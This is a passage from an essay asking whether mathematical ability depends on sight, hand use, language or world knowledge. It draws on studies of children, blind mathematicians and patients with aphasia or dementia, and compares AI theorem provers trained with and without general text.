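| Subtraction and division read aloud | 45% | 59% |
| Shopping problem without paper, first try | 36% | 1% |
| Shopping problem, second try with a hint | 50% | 5% |

The shopping problem described a boy who takes 200 rupees to the market and buys two vegetables. Schoolchildren know this kind of story from their lessons, but only 1% of them solved the problem at the first attempt.

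Market children often broke a hard calculation into easy ones, turning 11 × 43 into 430 + 43. Many schoolchildren instead worked out 24 × 8 on paper by adding up eight 24s, and some made tally marks and counted them. When the researchers gave market children less familiar problems, the children used pen and paper more and did worse. With two goods sold in unfamiliar units, 61% were right and 41% wrote something down, compared with 96% and 4% with their own goods and prices. So abstract problems may be hard for these children partly because they lead them to use school methods they never properly learned.

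Banerjee and colleagues tested some simpler explanations too. Starting with market problems made the market children less stressed but no better at abstract subtraction. Paying for correct answers didn't measurably help either group. Basing addition and multiplication problems on familiar, concrete things raised market children's scores from 64% to 72% but lowered schoolchildren's from 78% to 73%.

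The researchers couldn't assign children to markets at random, and the schoolchildren in the first Delhi comparison were on average a grade ahead. This weakens the comparison between the groups, but not the contrast between how the same child did at a stall and on a test. Banerjee told MIT News that the revelation for him was "that the one doesn't translate into the other".

These market children had plenty of embodied knowledge of quantities, but it wasn't enough to teach them formal arithmetic. The schoolchildren had learned more formal arithmetic without the market experience, but they too had grown up handling objects and being around people. Their results don't show that a learner with no such experience could learn formal arithmetic.

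The study also bears on Yudkowsky's argument that reasoning learned for one purpose readily extends to others. These children often failed to extend their reasoning from one kind of arithmetic to another. He might reply that they had learned separate tricks for separate situations, as a shallow mind would, and that his claim was about systems far better at mathematics.

### Hands and the start of learning

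Some researchers think the number sense is partly a sense for action. *Number-action coupling across the lifespan* (Prabhu, Giraud and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which 48 newborns saw a changing number of items together with a hand that opened or closed. The babies looked longer when the number and the hand's opening grew or shrank together, but only when the hand was biological.

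Number sense is linked to movement in adults too. In *Sensorimotor mechanisms selective to numerosity derived from individual differences*, Anobile, Petrizzo and colleagues (2024) asked people to press a key a given number of times, from 8 to 32, while repeating the syllable "ba" so that they couldn't count. The standard deviation of the number of presses was about 17% of the average for every target, whether people tapped fast or slowly. People who were more precise at one number also tended to be more precise at nearby numbers, but this relationship was weaker for distant numbers. The researchers infer that at least two mechanisms turn numbers into actions, one for lower numbers and one for higher ones. In their earlier experiments, a few seconds of fast tapping made people underestimate the number of dots shown afterward near the hand.

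This is decent evidence that the brain connects number with movement, but it doesn't explain exact arithmetic. For a target of 32, a standard deviation of 17% is more than five presses, so people confuse neighbouring numbers when tapping, just as they do when looking at dots. They could press a key exactly 32 times if the researchers let them count. The newborns in the hand experiment weren't using their own hands, and Prabhu and colleagues warn that such studies don't show that representing numbers requires action.

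Hands may matter more for learning to count. Prabhu and colleagues report that children who are better at telling their fingers apart by touch or have better control of their hands tend to be better at counting and arithmetic, but their review describes the causal evidence as limited. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (Chen and Monroy, 2026) describes a study with a clearer causal result, though about space rather than number. It involved 30 six-month-olds who couldn't yet move around by themselves. Those randomly chosen to practice in a wheeled walker became better than the others at telling an object from its mirror image. Chen and Monroy consider it an open question whether early differences in movement have lasting effects on thinking.

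Something can help children start learning mathematics without being required for doing it. Fingers are probably an example, since children who begin by counting on them later calculate in their heads. The number sense may be another, since it is most closely linked to early mathematical abilities and practising it seems to help mainly children who are behind. A sharp number sense isn't required, because the weak correlation implies that about 42% of people in the worse half at comparing dots are in the better half at mathematics. However, everyone in these studies presumably had *some* number sense, so the studies can't show whether a child could learn arithmetic without any.

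A machine may not need a number sense. The number sense may help a child by giving the first number words a meaning, so that the child understands "eight" as more than "four" before being able to count to either. A prover working in Lean can derive the order of the numbers from their definition. These experiments don't show whether it would need some substitute for intuition to choose definitions or decide which theorems are worth proving, because none of them went beyond elementary mathematics.

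## Mathematics in people who lack sight, hand use, language or world knowledge

Blindness, strokes and dementia sometimes take away one ability, such as sight or knowledge of the world, and leave many others intact. Nobody could deliberately remove these abilities to see how a person's mathematics changed, so these cases are the nearest thing to an ablation in humans. They are easier to interpret with some idea of what a mathematician's brain does when no ability has been lost.

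### Brain areas that respond to mathematics

In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally qualified specialists in subjects such as literature and history. They used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain are working harder. Participants heard each statement, thought about it for four seconds, then pressed a button for true, false or meaningless. Of the 90 statements, 72 came from algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, including "The Euclidean orthogonal group has exactly two connected components". The other 18 were about history and nature, including a claim that the ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who couldn't pay their debts.

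The mathematicians got 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge statements right. The other specialists did equally well on general knowledge (64%) but got only 37% of the mathematical statements right, where guessing would give 33%.

While the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose on both sides of the brain in the intraparietal sulcus (a groove near the top of the parietal lobe), the lower temporal lobe, and parts of the frontal lobe. All four branches of mathematics produced nearly the same pattern. Thinking about general knowledge activated different areas, including the front of the temporal lobes. The language areas were active while people listened to mathematical and general-knowledge statements, but mathematicians hardly used them once they started thinking about the mathematics. The only overlap between mathematics and sentence processing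 was a very small patch in a frontal language area, and it wasn't statistically significant in individual brains.

The same mathematical areas also responded to simple subtraction and to the sight of numerals, even in people who had studied no mathematics since school. Amalric and Dehaene conclude that advanced mathematics and the number sense have common roots. That may be right, but training the number sense hasn't reliably improved arithmetic, so two abilities can evidently share a brain area without one depending much on the other.

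These areas also overlap with a network that becomes active in many kinds of demanding problem-solving. Amalric and Dehaene answer that effort alone can't explain their results, because the mathematical questions that mathematicians found easiest produced more activity than the general-knowledge questions they found hardest. This is good evidence against effort as the explanation, but a question about groups usually takes some reasoning, while one about Greek debtors mostly tests memory. The areas might serve many kinds of step-by-step reasoning, including mathematics. That would fit Yudkowsky's idea of shared machinery fairly well, though the machinery would be for reasoning rather than for facts about the world.

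Children seem to have much the same network before they start school. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, scanned 53 French children aged five or six and rescanned many of them one and two years later. The children judged sentences such as "Three plus three is six" and "The ant is a black insect". Even at the first scan, mathematical sentences activated a network like the adult one. Its response then grew stronger in several areas, and in two of them the children's number skills predicted the increase better than their age or time at school did. The researchers warn that the early pattern could partly reflect earlier learning at home or in preschool.

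Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but they can't show which are necessary for it or how the network developed. A neuroscientist outside the project told Scientific American (*How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*) that a better test would be to teach advanced mathematics to people who don't know it and watch what changes. People who lack an ability provide another test, because if they can still do mathematics, that ability isn't necessary for it.

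### Sight

If mathematics develops out of seeing shapes and groups of objects, people who have never seen should find it difficult or do it with different parts of the brain. Some historical cases suggest that they needn't find it difficult. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight in his first year, became Lucasian professor of mathematics at Cambridge in the eighteenth century and lectured on light and colour. Bernard Morin, who was also blind, worked out how to turn a sphere inside out, a famously hard problem in spatial geometry.

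In *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) gave the same 90 statements to three blind men with advanced mathematical training. Participant A lost his sight gradually between the ages of three and ten, and teaches at a leading French university. Participant B went blind at 11 and is a prominent geometer. Participant C was born without functioning eyes, has a doctorate in mathematical logic, and works as a research engineer.

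| | Advanced mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 15 sighted mathematicians | 63% | 65% |
| A, blind by 10 | 67% | 63% |
| B, blind at 11 | 79% | 73% |
| C, blind from birth | 44% | 64% |

A and B used the same main brain areas as sighted mathematicians. C showed much less activity, perhaps because he had less mathematical training than the others and found the questions hard. In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the results held for simpler mathematics, such as the expansion of (a + b)² and the fact that an equilateral triangle divides into two right triangles. This time C's brain showed the usual pattern too. The three men scored 100%, 88% and 83% on geometry, compared with an average of 80% for sighted mathematicians.

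The blind men also showed activity in the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, which normally processes vision. Amalric and colleagues couldn't tell whether the men were forming mental images or their brains had repurposed unused visual tissue for mathematics.

According to the paper, its results refute a link between mathematical expertise and visual experience, but only C had never seen anything, and he was the one who struggled with the advanced statements. A and B could have learned about shapes by sight before they went blind. C's results on the easier statements and Saunderson's career are good evidence that people can learn a lot of mathematics without sight, but weaker evidence that sight makes no difference at the highest level.

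There is more evidence for simple numbers. *A number-form area in the blind* (Abboud, Maidenbaum and colleagues, 2015) studied a part of the right temporal lobe that responds more to written numerals than to letters. Nine blind people trained for 25 to 30 hours on a device that turns pictures into music, with pitch and timing conveying shape and instruments conveying colour. They then listened to the shapes I, V and X and, depending on the instruction, named the colour, the letter or the Roman numeral (1, 5 or 10). They got between 86% and 90% right on each task. The sounds were identical across tasks, but the area was more active when people treated the shapes as numbers. So the area doesn't need visual input to tell numbers from letters, and it seems to respond to what a symbol stands for.

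Blind people may also connect numbers with space. In *Numbers in the Blind's "Eye"*, Salillas, Graná and colleagues (2009) had seven blind and seven sighted people listen to a small or large number and then press a button when they heard a tone in one ear. Both groups were about 28 milliseconds faster when a small number came before a tone in the left ear or a large number before one in the right. The sighted people showed an early sensory brain response, while the blind people showed a later one associated with working memory. But the experiment was adapted from one by Fischer and colleagues that failed to replicate in a much larger study, and an effect of 28 milliseconds in 14 people isn't strong evidence that either group has a mental number line.

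A larger study, *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people* (Sigismondi, Xu and colleagues, 2024), found that blind and sighted people represented space differently but were about equally accurate at arithmetic. It tested 19 people who had lost their sight before the age of five and 19 sighted people. In one task, participants added two numbers, subtracted a third, and compared the result with a target. In another, they imagined walking across a clock face from one number to another. During these imagined walks, activity in a brain area involved in navigation varied with direction in a pattern that fit a hexagonal grid in sighted people and a square grid in blind people. The evidence for this contrast is somewhat shaky, because a direct comparison didn't find the hexagonal signal significantly weaker in the blind group. If the difference is real, people can represent space quite differently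 and still be equally good at simple sums, which doesn't fit well with the idea that arithmetic rests on imagined movement along a path.

Cappagli, Cuturi and colleagues (2022) report the main evidence on the other side in *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers*. They asked eight blind children, 13 with low vision and 12 sighted but blindfolded children to slide a cursor along a 20-centimetre ruler to where a given number should go. The ruler ran from 0 to 20 or from −20 to 0. On average, the sighted children missed by 6.5% of the ruler's length (about 1.3 centimetres) and the blind children by 9.3% (about 1.9 centimetres). The children with low vision did worst, missing by 10% for positive numbers and 13% for negative ones.

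This difference is real, but the task measures more than knowledge of numbers. A child who knows that 15 is three-quarters of the way to 20 can still misjudge three-quarters of a ruler by touch. The blind children also did no worse than those with low vision, which suggests that lack of sight wasn't the whole problem. Cappagli and colleagues didn't test calculation, but they cite an earlier study in which children blind from birth performed normally at counting, arithmetic and placing numbers on a line.

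These studies address only part of the question about bodies. Blind people can touch and move things, walk around, and talk with people who see. C had presumably put objects into piles as a child, which is all that Lakoff and Núñez's first metaphor requires. So the blind mathematicians are evidence against the idea that mathematics comes from seeing, but hardly against the idea that it comes from handling things.

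### Hands

Hand use is a better test of that theory, because people collect objects with their hands and many children first calculate on their fingers. Children with good finger control tend to be better at arithmetic, as the previous section described. If children got their understanding of number from their fingers, those who used their fingers less should fall behind.

Blind children seem not to need finger counting to learn arithmetic. Chen and Monroy report that they count on their fingers less than sighted children do, but are at least as good at counting and mental arithmetic. They may rely more on memory for spoken numbers. Finger counting therefore seems to be one of several possible aids. But blind children have working hands and use them constantly for other things, so the result doesn't show whether children could learn arithmetic without using their hands at all.

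Children with congenital hemiplegia, who have had weakness or poor control on one side of the body since birth, come closer to lacking the use of a hand, but their arithmetic is hard to interpret. Most have one good hand, with five fingers to count on, so normal calculation would show only that children don't need two good hands. Poor calculation could have another cause, because hemiplegia usually results from a brain injury, which could affect arithmetic directly. Their early experience may also differ. Chen and Monroy describe a study of 22 infants with cerebral palsy, the broader group of conditions that includes congenital hemiplegia, whose caregivers named objects for them less often than other caregivers did. A delay in learning number words could therefore come from hearing fewer words.

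A stricter test would need children with normal brains and normal teaching who had never been able to grasp or move anything. Even these children would have felt other people move them and watched other people handle objects.

### Language

The linguist Noam Chomsky has suggested that mathematics is an offshoot of language. The two have a similar structure, in that order matters in both. "The man killed the lion" means something different from "The lion killed the man", just as 59 − 13 gives a different answer from 13 − 59. Someone who lost the ability to use word order might therefore lose the ability to subtract as well.

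Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested this with three men in their fifties who had severe aphasia, a loss of language, from extensive damage to the language areas on the left side of the brain. They could still match most single words to pictures, but their grammar was very poor. Whether they heard or read a sentence, they did no better than chance at choosing between a picture of a man killing a lion and one of a lion killing a man. None could put together a new sentence.

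The researchers then gave them written problems that require the same sensitivity to order:

- **Reversed pairs**, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, or 60 ÷ 12 and 12 ÷ 60.
- **Brackets**, as in 20 − (5 + 3), which is 12 but comes out as 18 if someone works from left to right and ignores the brackets.
- **Endless sequences**, in which the men wrote a number between 1 and 2, then a bigger one that was still less than 2, and so on ten times.

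All three could do the basic calculations and solve problems that depended on brackets and order. One had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training, but the other two had left school after about ten years. So adults can apply rules about order and nesting to numbers after losing the ability to apply them to sentences. This fits the brain scans, in which mathematicians barely used their language areas while thinking about mathematics.

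All three men still understood digits up to 20 perfectly and could write down in digits how many counters they saw. Two of them could write the number as a word less than a fifth of the time. One could say how many counters there were only by counting aloud from one, so he had no way to say "zero". The study shows that people can calculate without grammar, but it leaves open whether they can calculate without symbols, because digits are symbols with strict rules of their own.

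Some people with aphasia lose more of their arithmetic. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who could still add and subtract fairly well but was very bad at multiplication and division. In longer subtractions, she often took the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever was on top. That rule gives 26 for 52 − 38, rather than 14. Children learning to subtract make the same mistake.

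A plausible explanation for her trouble with multiplication is that most people learn their times tables by heart as a string of words, so damage to language may damage the tables while leaving other arithmetic intact. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, a 2023 review, describes a brain-scanning study of 28 adults that found a similar division. The angular gyrus was most active when people remembered an answer, while a wider network in the frontal and parietal lobes was active when they worked it out.

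Of the four questions about AI, the one about general training data comes closest to being about language, since most of that data is text. Varley's patients give some reason to think that a system can calculate without being able to handle ordinary sentences. But they had heard and read them for decades before losing that ability, which is about as much general data as a human can get.

### World knowledge

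The ignorant theorem prover would know mathematics but not what a dog or a candle is. The closest human equivalent is a person with semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean and what things are. In its earlier stages, the disease often spares memory for recent events and the ability to reason about patterns.

*Dissociations in numerical abilities revealed by progressive cognitive decline* (Cappelletti, Kopelman and colleagues, 2005) follows a retired banker, known as IH, for about three years from October 1997. Much of his left temporal lobe had wasted away. He could name 40% of pictures in 1996, 8% in 1998 and none in 1999. He couldn't name any of 15 real objects or define any of 73 words. In 1996 he could usually pick which of two pictures went with a third, but later he did no better than chance. *The Man Who Could Read Only Numbers* describes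 a patient of the same research team who couldn't sort pictures of animals by whether they lived in England.

IH's arithmetic held up much better. The table gives his percentage of correct answers, with those of healthy people for comparison.

| Task | Healthy people | Oct 1997–Aug 1998 | Oct 1998–Feb 1999 | Mar 1999–Mar 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit addition | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
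| Single-digit multiplication | 90 | 73 | 84 | 73 |
| Longer written addition | 99 | 99 | 99 | 96 |
| Longer written subtraction | 98 | 96 | 99 | 93 |
| Longer written multiplication | 95 | 69 | 55 | 48 |
| Longer written division | 95 | 62 | 66 | 71 |

He could also put numbers in order, place them along a line and make up amounts with tokens. He read number words correctly but couldn't read words like "candle" (Cappelletti, Kopelman and Butterworth, in *Why semantic dementia drives you to the dogs*).

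The multiplication results are the most interesting because IH, as he forgot his times tables, invented ways around them without prompting. For 8 × 6, he doubled 6 to get 12 and then added four 12s. When he stopped using the school method for long multiplication, he worked out 23 × 35 by writing down 350 twice and adding 3 × 35 = 105 to get 805. For 19 × 17, he found 20 × 17 = 340 and subtracted 17, the same method as finding 27 × 18 from 27 × 20.

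These methods work only because of general laws, such as the one that lets someone multiply the parts of a number separately and add the results. IH used his methods for multiplication and never tried them on problems where they wouldn't apply. Cappelletti and colleagues conclude that he still understood arithmetic, although he had lost most of his other concepts and many number facts.

His understanding did have gaps. In the second period, he got 21 of the 35 problems that involved multiplying by 0 or 1 wrong, and these made up more than half his errors in single-digit multiplication. Someone with a firm grasp of multiplication shouldn't need to remember that 4 × 0 is 0. He also made more mistakes with his own methods as time went on. He seems to have understood enough to build a clever procedure, but not enough to notice when his answer to an easy problem was wrong.

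By August 2000 IH could no longer say which of two numbers was larger, possibly because he didn't understand the question. He read "hundred" as "hospital" and "thousand" as "Thursday". He still got 73% of single-digit additions right.

Another patient had lost the facts that people attach to particular numbers, but could still do arithmetic with them. The title of Cappelletti, Jansari and colleagues (2008), *A case of selective impairment of encyclopaedic numerical knowledge*, continues with the words "when December 25th is no longer Christmas day, but '20 + 5' is still 25". Similarly, a prover trained only on Lean could do arithmetic with 25, but nothing in its training would connect the number to Christmas.

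Unlike IH, some patients with semantic dementia fail to recognise arithmetic signs or make mistakes in written procedures even at an early stage. His case is still evidence, because the disease damages different areas in different people, and one person who calculates without an ability is enough to show that calculation can continue without it. But researchers may have written about IH partly because he was unusual.

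IH also knew more about the world than the prover would. In 1998 he still knew quite a lot about sport and politics, remembered everyday events, could use money and tell the time, and played the lottery, which suggests he still had goals. The blind mathematicians and the men with aphasia had goals too, so none of these cases is evidence about whether mathematics needs agency. IH's case is good evidence that an adult can do school arithmetic with very little world knowledge. But he wasn't asked to prove any theorems, and his career in banking must have given him far more practice with arithmetic than most people get.

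### Learning and performing

*The Psychologist*, a British magazine, pointed out that Varley's patients hadn't had brain damage from birth, so people might still need language to learn mathematics. The same objection applies to IH. Losing something after learning mathematics can show whether a person needs it to keep doing mathematics, but not whether they needed it to learn.

The simplest explanation of the evidence on language is that people need a language, or at least a list of count words, to learn exact numbers, but can do without most of their language afterward. The Nicaraguan homesigners, who grew up without a language, struggled with exact numbers above three, while Varley's patients, who lost most of their language as adults, could still solve calculations that contained brackets. Amalric and Dehaene also say that their scans don't rule out a temporary role for language areas while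 children are learning.

The role of sight is easier to judge because some people never have it. C learned advanced mathematics without ever having seen, and Saunderson did so with no memory of seeing. People therefore seem not to need sight to learn or do mathematics.

No one has found a comparable case for world knowledge. IH had more than 50 years of normal experience before he fell ill, and that experience could have shaped how he understood numbers even after he had forgotten what most objects were. A child who knew nothing about objects and people couldn't follow a teacher, so if the child failed to learn mathematics, researchers couldn't tell whether the difficulty was with the mathematics itself or with following the lessons.

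This difference matters for the ignorant theorem prover because developers could build one in two ways. They could train a model on general data and then remove what it knows about the world, or distil its mathematical skill into a narrower model. This would be a little like what happened to IH, whose case suggests that at least arithmetic could survive the loss. Or they could train a system on nothing but mathematics from the start. No human has ever tried to learn that way, but this is weak evidence against the approach, because a child needs some knowledge of the world to understand what a teacher is saying and why it matters, whereas a prover can learn from a program that only accepts or rejects its proofs.

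## AI mathematicians trained with and without general text

Several AI systems have learned mathematics from little more than axioms and a program that checks proofs. Others were also trained on code or mathematical papers, and the strongest were trained on text about almost every subject. Systems trained on more text generally prove harder theorems, but general text may not be the reason, because the systems trained on the most text also had the most computing power and the most mathematics to learn from.

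### Learning from axioms alone

In 2024 Gabriel Poesia and colleagues built Minimo, which may be the closest anyone has come to the ignorant theorem prover. It starts with a set of axioms, a program that knows which steps the axioms allow, and a small neural network with random parameters. It never reads a sentence of English or a human proof. It resembles the setter and solver that Ngo imagined, except that one network plays both parts. It learns by repeating a cycle:

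1. The network writes conjectures one symbol at a time. The program offers only symbols that can still lead to a meaningful statement, so even an untrained network can't write something like "3 + = +".
2. The network tries to prove each conjecture. It suggests steps, and a search program explores them.
3. When a search succeeds, the system works out how likely the network was to produce that proof. If the proof was an unlikely one, the system labels the conjecture hard.
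4. Training makes the successful steps more likely and teaches the network which conjectures earned which label. In the next round, the system asks it for hard ones.

An untrained network proves very little, so Minimo also learns from failed searches. For example, it might try to prove that 1 + 1 = 1. The axioms let it rewrite 1 + 1 as the number after 1 + 0, then as the number after 1, which is 2. The attempt fails because the conjecture is false, but it contains a correct proof that 1 + 1 = 2. Minimo trains on that proof as if 1 + 1 = 2 had been the goal.

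Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo from axioms in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. The conjectures it could prove became harder from round to round, and it got better at proving beginner-level theorems written by people, which it hadn't trained on. But its difficulty label measures only how hard a statement is for the network to prove, and a statement can be hard to prove without being interesting. Minimo is good evidence that a system can start learning mathematics from axioms, though it was far too small to test how far such learning can go.

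### Geometry without human proofs

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, also learned without human proofs, and it reached olympiad level. Its deduction program applies the rules of geometry until nothing new follows, and then its language model suggests points to add to the diagram. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model might suggest adding the midpoint of the third side. A line from there to the opposite corner divides the triangle into two triangles with matching sides, and the deduction program can then finish the proof.

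To train the language model, the developers generated random diagrams and had the deduction program find what followed from each. They then traced every conclusion back to the parts of the diagram it depended on. Whenever a proof used a point that wasn't in the conclusion, they had an example of a useful extra point. This gave them 100 million theorems with proofs, about nine million of which needed extra points. They trained the model only on this data, starting from random parameters.

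The developers tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. An average gold medallist would have solved about 26 of them.

| What suggested the extra points | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (deduction program alone) | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules that people wrote by hand | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's own model | 25 |

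A model trained only on synthetic geometry beat GPT-4, a far larger model trained on much of the web. This shows that a system can solve hard olympiad problems without any general text. It wasn't a fair test of general data, since GPT-4 had no special training for the task and is now a very old model. Geometry suits training on synthetic data unusually well, because a short list of rules covers most of what olympiad problems require and a computer can draw unlimited diagrams. Random statements in number theory are more likely to be trivial, false or hopelessly difficult.

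### AlphaProof and its translator

AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, covers much more of mathematics and needed more human-written training material. Its network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of computer code and mathematical text. It then learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. Most of its skill came from the third stage, reinforcement learning, in which it tried to prove or disprove millions of formal statements and Lean checked the results.

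People have written far too few problems in Lean for this training, so the developers had a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, translate about a million problems from English. This produced around 80 million formal statements. Even an inaccurate translation is a usable exercise, because Lean can still check a proof of the resulting statement.

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It took up to three days to solve them, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. One of the two problems it failed to solve involved a snail called Turbo crossing a board with hidden monsters. People had translated the problem into Lean beforehand, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of knowledge about snails.

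In AlphaProof, most of the general knowledge was in the model that supplied the training problems, not in the prover. The prover was trained on mathematical English and code but not on the web at large. This is a possible design for a theorem prover with little general knowledge, although its developers would still need a general-purpose model to supply the problems.

### Specialists that began as generalists

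Companies mostly don't publish how they train their best mathematical models. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) therefore look for clues in open provers, naming Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, both from 2025. Each proves theorems in Lean and does little else. But each began as a general-purpose language model, and its developers specialised it only later, by training it on a huge number of formal proofs, many of them machine-written.

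The later mathematical training matters a great deal. On a standard set of contest problems in Lean, with 32 attempts at each, a Goedel prover with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than DeepSeek's prover with 671 billion. Its better mathematical training made up for starting from a much smaller general-purpose model.

Start-ups devoted to mathematics have done well too. Zeng and colleagues report that two of them, Axiom and Harmonic, announced a score of 8 out of 12 on the 2025 Putnam exam, a very hard contest for undergraduates, and a contribution to solving one of Paul Erdős's open problems. Another, Math Inc., wrote a formal proof of a strong version of the prime number theorem, which people who formalise mathematics had long found difficult. Some of these companies' ambitions extend beyond mathematics. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski describes their underlying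 pitch as the claim that a machine that masters mathematical reasoning can master intelligence. If that claim is right, an AI built to prove theorems may not stay ignorant enough of other subjects to be safe.

These were strong results for 2025. In 2026, though, models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved the most famous open problems.

### What reading adds

Comparing whole systems can't show how much general text contributed, because they differ in too many ways. An ablation can do better, and the first good one dates from 2020. Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI built GPT-f, a language model that proved theorems in Metamath, an older proof checker. They trained some copies only on Metamath proofs. They first trained others on ordinary web text, or on mathematical text such as papers, code and answers from a question-and-answer site. The largest model proved just under a third of the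 test theorems when trained only on Metamath proofs, and roughly two-fifths when first trained on mathematical text. Ordinary text also helped, but less.

Zeng and colleagues studied whether training on text also helps a model work out an idea missing from its mathematical training data, in this case the number zero. They trained models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zeros appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10. They then tested the models on 1,000 sums that contained zero as a number, such as 3 − 3 = 0 or 2 + 6 + 0 = 8.

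The researchers first trained some of the models on English web text. They tried to keep arithmetic out of it by turning numerals into words and discarding any document that still contained symbols such as + or =. About 45% of the documents remained.

Without examples of zero, none of the models learned to use it, regardless of what text they had been trained on. Two open models about eight times as large also failed. The researchers then added sums with zeros to the training set. With 64 of these sums, the model already trained on English text got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. The model with no earlier training on text needed more examples to do as well. On average, training on text first cut the number of examples needed by 48.5% (95% confidence interval: 41.2% to 55.9%).

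Training on text therefore helped the models learn zero faster but didn't help them come up with it. People took a long time to come up with it too. According to Zeng and colleagues, about 24 centuries passed between zero's Babylonian beginnings and its first formal definition as a number, by the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta in 628. So a small model that doesn't come up with zero in one training run may not lack anything that people have.

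The difficulty may also have had more to do with zero's place at the end of the range of digits than with the idea of nothing. When the researchers withheld other digits in the same way, the model did best with those in the middle of the range and worst with zero and nine. In base 8, it did worst with zero and seven. The model seems to handle an unfamiliar number more easily when it falls between familiar ones than when it falls outside their range.

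The comparison behind the 48.5% figure was also unequal. By the paper's figures, one model processed about 48 billion tokens in the English stage before its arithmetic training began, and the other model had no equivalent training. The English text also wasn't entirely free of arithmetic. Its numerals had been turned into words, so a model could learn from ordinary sentences that "three" and "four" are used in similar ways.

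It would have been fairer to train the comparison model for those 48 billion tokens on data with structure but no facts. Earlier work suggests that such training can help a lot. In 2021 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues pretrained models on exercises with random symbols. For instance, a model given the rule "A + B" and told to replace A with "xy" and B with "z" had to write "xy + z". In other exercises, the model had to work out the replacements from the result. The exercises contained no facts, but models pretrained on them were later better at predicting steps in formal proofs.

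Michael Hu and colleagues found something similar for English in 2025. They briefly trained a billion-parameter model on artificial languages made of nested and interleaved brackets, then trained it on English. The model reached the same accuracy at predicting English with about a third less training overall than it needed without the brackets. English may likewise prepare a model for proofs by giving it practice with long stretches of symbols, rather than by teaching it facts about the world.

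The advantage of earlier reading may also fade as training continues. For AlphaGeometry 2, the 2025 successor to AlphaGeometry, two models were trained on synthetic geometry, one from scratch and one that had already learned from other mathematical data. The second began ahead, but by the end of training the two predicted proofs equally well. Needing half as many examples is a big advantage when examples are scarce, but hardly any when a program can generate them without limit. Research mathematics has plenty of theorems to practise on, but no examples of the idea that solves an open problem.

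None of these experiments is a strong argument against Ngo, who never said that training only on mathematics would be the quickest way.

### The proofs of 2026

The year's results are too advanced to explain by studying any of these small models. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Over the summer, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Anthropic's Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebraic geometry problem that had been open for 87 years. In August, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. People had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude's work consisted of translation and filling in gaps.

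In September, OpenAI used a large team of AI agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving liquids and gases that carries a million-dollar prize. The agents took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 putting the result into Lean and checking it. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem and 300 billion on all the problems they attempted, which would have cost some $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

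Refuting two standard assumptions in computer science took far less. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², and many computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. They had assumed the same about the n³ time needed to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the first improvement would save less than 2% of the time even if the new method had no overhead. The results matter because researchers had used the old exponents to argue that many other problems are hard.

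An Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found an algorithm that makes that problem easier, writing 16 million tokens with no human input. The computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result. The algorithm is a modified version of one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and it skips computing results that aren't needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same kind of approach with other algebraic identities, without success.

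The next big result also came from combining existing work. On 6 October, OpenAI released 377 results, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The most important was a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function lie exactly on a line. OpenAI's proof showed that they are at most 3/8 away from it, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had expected any such proof to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine reports that this one used hidden connections between old ones.

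Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) counts about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the proof's 17 million lines and describes ingredients from all over number theory. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

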